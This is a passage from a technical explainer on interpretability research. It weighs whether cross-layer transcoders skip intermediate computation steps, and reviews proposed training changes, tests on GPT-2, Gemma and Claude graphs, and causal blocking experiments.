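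Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, but thought faithfulness required more. Two models could both multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no choice of inputs would reveal the difference. Another commenter asked whether the circuit matters if a single layer can perform the whole task. Lange replied that no one-layer account can be faithful to a network with two separate steps, and that a CLT is meant to show researchers how the original model solved the task.

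The two positions differ less if predictions include the effects of intervening inside the model, which Ameisen and colleagues test when they measure mechanistic faithfulness. The two multiplying models would respond differently if someone changed a running total halfway through. The commenter's standard may be enough for forecasting ordinary outputs, but a researcher who wants to suppress an intermediate result, or to check that the model calculated one at all, needs to know the actual steps.

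### Changing the penalty

Lange and colleagues consider a change to the training loss the most promising option, though they had not tried it when they published. The penalty would add up a separate norm for each layer's decoder instead of taking one norm of all the decoders together. A feature that writes with unit strength to four layers would then have a penalty of 4, the same as four separate features.

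Jakob Hansen reported in a comment on the post that he had tried summed norms while training CLTs for Qwen 3. The change had little effect on how active features were spread across layers. It also produced a wider range of decoder norms, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to choose.

The tanh may explain why so little changed. If the summed norm stays inside a single tanh, the penalty for a feature still cannot exceed 1. When $c$ times the activation is 1, summing the norms raises the penalty for a feature that writes to four layers only from 0.96 to just under 1.00, while four separate features still have a total penalty of 3.05. Merging would stop lowering the penalty only if each layer had its own tanh.

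Summed norms have a drawback even without a tanh. Lindsey and colleagues used them for their 2024 crosscoders because they wanted to find layer-specific features, but noted that the joint norm achieves a better balance between reconstruction error and the total number of active features. Summing can also cause the opposite mistake to merging, which is splitting a shared feature. Researchers also use crosscoders to compare two models, and a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread explains that summed norms encourage features that belong to only one model. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes thousands of features that seemed to exist only in a chat model, but most were also present in the base model. A CLT with a similar penalty might split a concept that several layers share.

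### Limiting where features write or read

Another proposal is to let each feature write only to a window of the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a window of five would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. Features that persist for longer would have to repeat, and Lange and colleagues concede that a CLT could still skip steps within each window. They expect the restriction to prevent the worst cases, in which a feature jumps over many layers. It would not help in their toy network, where the skipped step is in the next layer. Preventing that would require a window of one layer, which would make the CLT a set of PLTs.

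Lindsey and colleagues had tried limiting crosscoders to windows of layers in 2024, mainly to save computation. The loss improved roughly linearly as they widened the window from one layer to the whole model, so no window size gave most of the benefit for a small fraction of the computation. They did not measure faithfulness.

Training could also discourage CLTs from concentrating their active features in a few layers. Lange and colleagues warn that a layer that does little would then have to fill its quota with spurious features. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an even spread in *Cross-Layer TopK*, although they were trying to improve reconstruction, not faithfulness. They trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, with exactly 360 active features per token. One version had to use ten at every layer, and another could distribute them freely. The even version left 27.64% of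 the variance in MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 27.07% for the free one, and its average replacement score was 0.58 instead of 0.62. The even spread therefore made both measures only slightly worse, but these results don't establish whether it makes a CLT more faithful.

The free version activated 13.8 features at layer 3, more than that layer's low reconstruction error would suggest, and only 0.9 at the last layer. Zhuo and colleagues connect the early surplus with the argument that extra decoders incur little penalty. The bias was moderate, because the largest share of features still went to the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. This design has no penalty on decoder norms. It ranks features by their activation times the joint norm of their decoders and keeps the top 360, so writing to more layers improves a feature's chance of selection.

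### Training for matching mechanisms

The remaining proposals add a term to the loss that compares the CLT with the model's internal workings. Lange and colleagues suggest rewarding features whose activations correlate with those of real neurons at each layer. Draye and colleagues tried optimizing the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy. That score also favors short paths, so optimizing it would probably not discourage skipping.

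Olah proposes matching Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, and the added term penalizes the difference between the real MLP's matrix and the transcoder's:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

Computing the full matrices would take an enormous amount of computation, but comparing their effects on random vectors gives the same result on average with far less. In the absolute-value experiment, this removed the memorized feature. Olah warns that a transcoder might satisfy the term with features that have large weights but are barely active. An exact match may also be undesirable, because neurons that serve many features at once add irrelevant entries to the real Jacobian.

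Real per-layer transcoders could do better by this measure. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) evaluates six of them for Gemma 3 models. In late layers, the transcoders' Jacobians matched the original MLP's less closely than the Jacobians of a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons did, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity.

For a CLT, the result depends on which input the Jacobian is taken with respect to. On the true input in the Boolean network, the output of layer 1 rises by 1 for every unit added to $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$. The lookup-table CLT doesn't respond to these values, so a comparison at layer 1's input would expose the skipped step. But this comparison would also penalize correct merging in the scattered network, where later MLPs read the inputs from the stream at their own layers but the merged feature reads them only once.

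Measuring the response to layer 0's input instead would miss the skipped step, because near the true input the original network's output is $(a-b-1)+(d-c-1)-1 = a-b-c+d-3$, which is also what $F$ computes. A comparison limited to how layer 1 responds to what layer 0 wrote would distinguish the Boolean network from the scattered one, since the scattered network has no such response. But it would still penalize merging amplification chains, because they do have that response.

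## What tests on language models show

Lange and colleagues knew the correct circuit in their Boolean network, but nobody knows the one in a language model, so it is harder to tell whether merging there removes only repetition or also removes distinct steps. The abstract of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* calls the evidence from real models preliminary. Anthropic's tests cover many more features, but most of these tests would not detect a skipped step.

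### More features in early layers

If CLTs turn deep computations into shallow ones, more features should be active in their early layers. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on 100 million tokens of web text, with 10,000 features per layer, and aimed for 12 to 15 active features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features at layer 0 as at later layers, while the PLTs had about the same number at every layer. They trained both jointly, with one loss summed over all layers, so joint training does not explain the difference.

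For Gemma 2 2B, the post reports how much of the positive contribution to the most likely next token came from features in the first few layers. With PLTs, the running total grew roughly in a straight line from the first layer to the last. With a CLT, it jumped at layer 1, and layers 0 and 1 together supplied nearly all of it. The post gives the number of prompts as 60 in the text but 45 in the plot's caption. This comparison is less controlled than the one on GPT-2 because the CLT came from Hanna and Piotrowski and the PLTs from Google's Gemma Scope, so they probably differ in more than which layers their features can write to.

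Harmless merging would also shift features toward early layers. Suppose that PLTs have 12 active features at every layer, and that after layer 0, nine of each 12 only repeat something from an earlier layer. A CLT that merged the repeats would have 12 active features at layer 0 and three at each later layer, a ratio of four to one, without losing any step. The Gemma result could arise in the same way, since a merged feature's later writes all count toward the layer where it reads, as in the two-layer amplification example.

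Lange and colleagues recommend looking for a skewed L0 as the most direct sign that a CLT has collapsed a computation. They consider a layer with clearly active neurons but no active CLT features a particularly strong sign. But the network that scatters its AND gates over many layers would show both signs, even though merging describes it correctly.

The degree of concentration in Gemma is harder to explain by repetition alone, because the model presumably computes something new after its second layer. However, some of the early features that Lange and colleagues found in a Gemma graph are active on almost every input. Such features behave like constants and can contribute a lot to an output without representing anything about the prompt.

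At least one CLT graph is less dominated by early layers. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a larger CLT, with 49,152 features per layer, on GPT-2 small. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" has its densest cluster of features in the later layers. Because this is a single pruned graph, it does not contradict the L0 measurements, but it shows that a CLT can leave influential features late in the model.

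Goodfire chose this prompt because Hanna, Liu and Variengien had worked out part of the mechanism in 2023, when they found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Several CLT features did something similar, but some were much narrower. One affected the predicted year only when the starting year was 11, and another only when it was between 6 and 14. Goodfire compares the narrowest ones to special-case lookups, as the critics' theory would predict. But Goodfire did not train PLTs for comparison and selected all the features with one prompt, so the narrowness may come from sparse training in general or from the choice of prompt.

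### The MIT license

The third result from Lange and colleagues bears more directly on whether merging removes distinct steps. They studied how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software license, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the PLT graph, two groups of features at the word "or" together make "sell" almost certain. One promotes all forms of "sell", including "sold" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in that form, such as "edit", "build" and "bake".

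The verb features also activate on text other than the license. Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features were active at the expected positions in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the controls. When the researchers steered the features with a strength of -0.7, the model under study wrote "selling" instead of "sell". Steering had a similar effect on a license the researchers made up.

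No counterpart to the verb features was found in the CLT graph. It did contain a feature promoting forms of "sell" and another that was active at the commas in the license's list of verbs, but these drew mainly on features in layers 0 and 1. The CLT graph therefore suggests that the model looks up the memorized text, whereas the PLT graph suggests that it applies general grammar and adds a small correction for that text.

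A feature active on many kinds of text does not repeat one that recognizes the MIT license, so if the model does use the verb features here, the CLT has lost a real intermediate result. The steering experiment is weaker evidence of that use than it appears. Lange and colleagues steered two features, one at layer 22 and one at layer 25, the model's last. Both features' decoders promote present-tense verbs, so pushing against those directions would make "sell" less likely whether or not the model had computed a separate verb feature. The activations on other lists are better evidence, though the features were inactive on nearly half of those lists.

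The CLT may also lack the verb feature for reasons other than merging. In Olah's absolute-value experiment, the transcoder's features for the three individual inputs that made up the memorized data point had rotated, so they no longer activated on it. The same could have happened to a verb feature in the CLT, because the MIT license appears in a vast number of code repositories. Running the CLT on the made-up license and the 20 verb lists would help settle this. If a verb feature activated on them, it would be missing only on the memorized text.

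Lange also said in the comments below the post that CLTs fail on memorized sequences, for reasons the team could not yet explain, so a step missing from the graph for a memorized license may not be typical. He and his colleagues concede that the model may use a lookup here, in which case the intermediate structure would be an artifact of the PLTs. This one case shows that the choice of tool can reverse the explanation of a behavior, but it does not establish which explanation is right.

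### Steps that CLTs keep

CLTs preserve some intermediate steps. In Anthropic's CLT graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas become active before the model answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this check is partly independent of the CLT, because the answer comes from the original model. If the CLT misrepresented the computation, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. Birardi and Paulo also used a CLT to swap state features in Gemma 2 2B, and their results support the same conclusion.

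One possible reason is that the question and the city are at different positions in the prompt, so no early feature can use both before attention brings them together.

Lindsey and colleagues found the Texas step in Gemma 2 2B too, along with shortcut paths that lead straight from Dallas to Austin. The model itself may contain such a shortcut, since a model can both memorize a common pair and work it out. A direct edge in a CLT graph may therefore accurately record a shortcut, or it may appear because the graph leaves out a step the model took.

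### What Anthropic's perturbation tests measure

Ameisen and colleagues measured mechanistic faithfulness by perturbing the original model and the local replacement model at one token position and comparing the resulting changes at later layers. They froze attention patterns in both models. They tried perturbations in random directions, perturbations in the directions that features read from, and changes to earlier features, which they consider the most realistic.

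One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The normalized mean squared error was about 0.4. If the error is relative to the size of the original's response, a cosine of 0.8 allows an error of at best

$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

so most of the mismatch at this point is in the direction of the response, not its size. Over more layers, the errors compound. The direction gets gradually worse, while the size can become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization is to blame for the size, because the local replacement model cannot rescale the stream as the original does.

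PLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. Their normalized error was lower than the CLTs' one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest PLTs it accumulated slightly faster over the following layers. One would expect the lower initial error if merging reduces accuracy somewhat, since a CLT feature that read the stream before the perturbation cannot respond to it. The error may accumulate faster later because paths in PLTs are longer and each step can add error.

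If CLTs routinely skipped important steps that PLTs captured, the gap in cosine similarity would probably be larger. The similar results are therefore some evidence that the problem is not widespread. They do not rule out a smaller number of serious omissions, which averages over many perturbations would hardly reveal.

In another test, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how the downstream features changed in the original model. The influence that the graphs assigned to pairs of features had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or the reverse. Influence along all paths was also a better predictor than direct edges or activations of how removing a feature affected the model's output.

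Some of this agreement is automatic, because direct edges are linear. If a researcher subtracts the source feature's output and holds the MLPs between source and target at precomputed values, the target's input must fall by the weight of the edge. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct edges when attention is frozen. If feature A excites B and B excites C, inhibiting A will inhibit B almost regardless of how the model works. The informative result is whether C and the output then also change.

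Even that may not expose a skipped step, as two interventions on the Boolean network and the simplified lookup feature $F$ illustrate.

| Intervention on the true input | Original network's output | CLT's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove all of $F$'s writes, holding both MLPs to the new values | 0 | 0 |
| Remove only $e$ and $h$ after layer 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the whole feature $F$ has the effect that the graph predicts, even though the graph's direct edge from $F$ to the output is false. The error can be detected only by intervening on the intermediate values. A high correlation between a feature's influence and the effect of removing it can therefore show that the feature matters without showing that the graph has the correct path from the feature to the output.

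Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting by holding the MLPs to precomputed values. Without this, the double counting grows quickly with more layers. If a third layer in the amplification example doubles the concept again, the merged feature writes 1, 2 and 4. Subtracting each write as the model runs leaves 1 after the first layer, 0 after the second and -4 after the third, though the correct answer is still 1.

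Lange and colleagues report that steering with CLTs was often less straightforward than they expected. They consider this consistent with unfaithful circuits, but not proof of them. Double counting could cause the same difficulty even in a CLT that had merged only true repeats. Double counting would not occur in the scattered network, because its later layers do not react to what the earlier ones write.

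### Are per-layer transcoders a fair yardstick?

The critics' evidence from real models consists mostly of differences between cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs). These differences are evidence against CLTs only if PLTs match the original model more closely.

There is good reason to expect that transcoders usually compute their outputs the way the model does. Olah argues that a transcoder can diverge only so far from the original model if it has to match it after every step. He compares this to two sorting algorithms, which are probably the same if they must have the same contents in memory after each operation. A per-layer transcoder has to get from each MLP's actual input to its output in a single step. A cross-layer transcoder has to match the same outputs, but the constraint is looser because it can produce a late output from a feature it computed many layers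 earlier.

It is not a guarantee even for PLTs, as the memorized point in the absolute-value experiment shows. Larger transcoders may also be less faithful. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared Jacobians in Anthropic's 18-layer model and found that transcoders appeared to match the original less well as they grew. This is partly because a transcoder's Jacobian cannot have a higher rank than the number of active features. With 50 active features, for example, its output can respond to at most 50 independent directions of change in the input.

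*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, by Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski, raises further doubts about PLT features. They examined 13 open-source transcoders and identified "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of one neuron in the original MLP. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone had about the same similarity, while all the other features together had about 0.05.

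Neuron features were also more reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and looked for features that appeared in both. In most configurations, more than half of the shared features were neuron features. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 were shared. In one type of transcoder, many of the other features had stayed close to their random starting weights.

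So if a PLT graph contains a step that a CLT graph lacks, the step may come from the PLT's training. A researcher could check whether the verb features in the MIT license match individual neurons and whether they reappear in retrained PLTs. Lange and colleagues report neither check. Passing these checks would make the step missing from the CLT graph much more credible, but failing them would not prove that the features are false, since Shabalin and Piotrowski also found meaningful features that combine several neurons.

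The same study includes a preliminary test of two open-source CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the share of its squared decoder norm that goes to later layers. Features with a larger share tended to have encoders that were less similar to that of any neuron at their own layer, with correlations between -0.59 and -0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this, together with their results on PLTs, to suggest that cross-layer connections are not faithful to the model.

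But cross-layer superposition would produce the same pattern. If a model spreads one feature over many neurons in several layers, the correct merged feature will write to several layers and won't match any single neuron. Every gate in the scattered network would look like this. The correlations therefore can't show whether a CLT has recovered a distributed feature or added a shortcut that the model doesn't use.

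### Blocking what one layer passes to the next

A more decisive test is to block what one layer passes to the next and see whether the behavior persists. Lange and colleagues call this the cleanest causal test. Removing a neuron altogether does not isolate the connection between layers, because it also removes the neuron's direct contribution to the output.

A researcher would let the earlier MLP write to the residual stream as usual, but subtract that write from the later MLP's input. The original later MLP must then compute its output from the altered input. Anthropic's method of holding MLPs to precomputed values would override this new output, and recomputing CLT features would only show how the CLT responds.

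The earlier examples give three different results:

| Circuit | Later layer's write, normal run | Later layer's write, connection blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel layers, each reading only the original input | 2 | 2 |
| Amplification, where the concept is already in the stream | 2 | 1 |
| Two steps, as in the Boolean network | 1 | 0 |

An amplification chain falls between the other two. Blocking an earlier layer's write should shrink the later writes that depend on it, but should not eliminate them if the original input still carries the concept. If the first layer of the chain creates the concept, though, blocking its write leaves the next layer with nothing to amplify, and the later write drops to 0, as in a two-step circuit. Whether the behavior survives is therefore a poor test for these chains by itself.

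A substitution would help to distinguish a layer that amplifies a city from one that retrieves its country. In the prompt `Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:`, a researcher could replace what an early layer wrote about Copenhagen with what it writes for Zagreb, but only in the input of a later MLP. The later MLP should strengthen Zagreb if it merely amplifies cities, and write Croatia if it retrieves the country. Merging an amplifying layer into an earlier Copenhagen feature would lose information about how the model maintains the concept, but would not hide a change of concept. Merging a retrieving layer would remove a distinct step.

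The two-way interaction between Copenhagen and Denmark features needs a separate test. PLTs show Denmark features strengthening later Copenhagen features, so blocking what the Denmark features write should weaken Copenhagen in the layers that follow. In the CLT, the merged Copenhagen features read the residual stream at layer 1, before the Denmark features write to it, so their writes should not change. If the Copenhagen writes in the original model weaken, the CLT graph has left out a real interaction. If they stay the same, the loop in the PLT graph is probably an artifact.

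These experiments are harder in a language model than in the Boolean network, where every value has its own direction. To block only what a layer wrote about Copenhagen, a researcher has to estimate the direction it was written in, perhaps from a PLT decoder, and any error in the estimate carries over into the test. Blocking the layer's whole output avoids this but also removes unrelated information. Ameisen and colleagues also note that inactive components may respond to a perturbation and dampen its effect, so a behavior could survive because another part of the model compensated. Measuring what the later MLP itself writes, before other layers can react, would reduce that risk.
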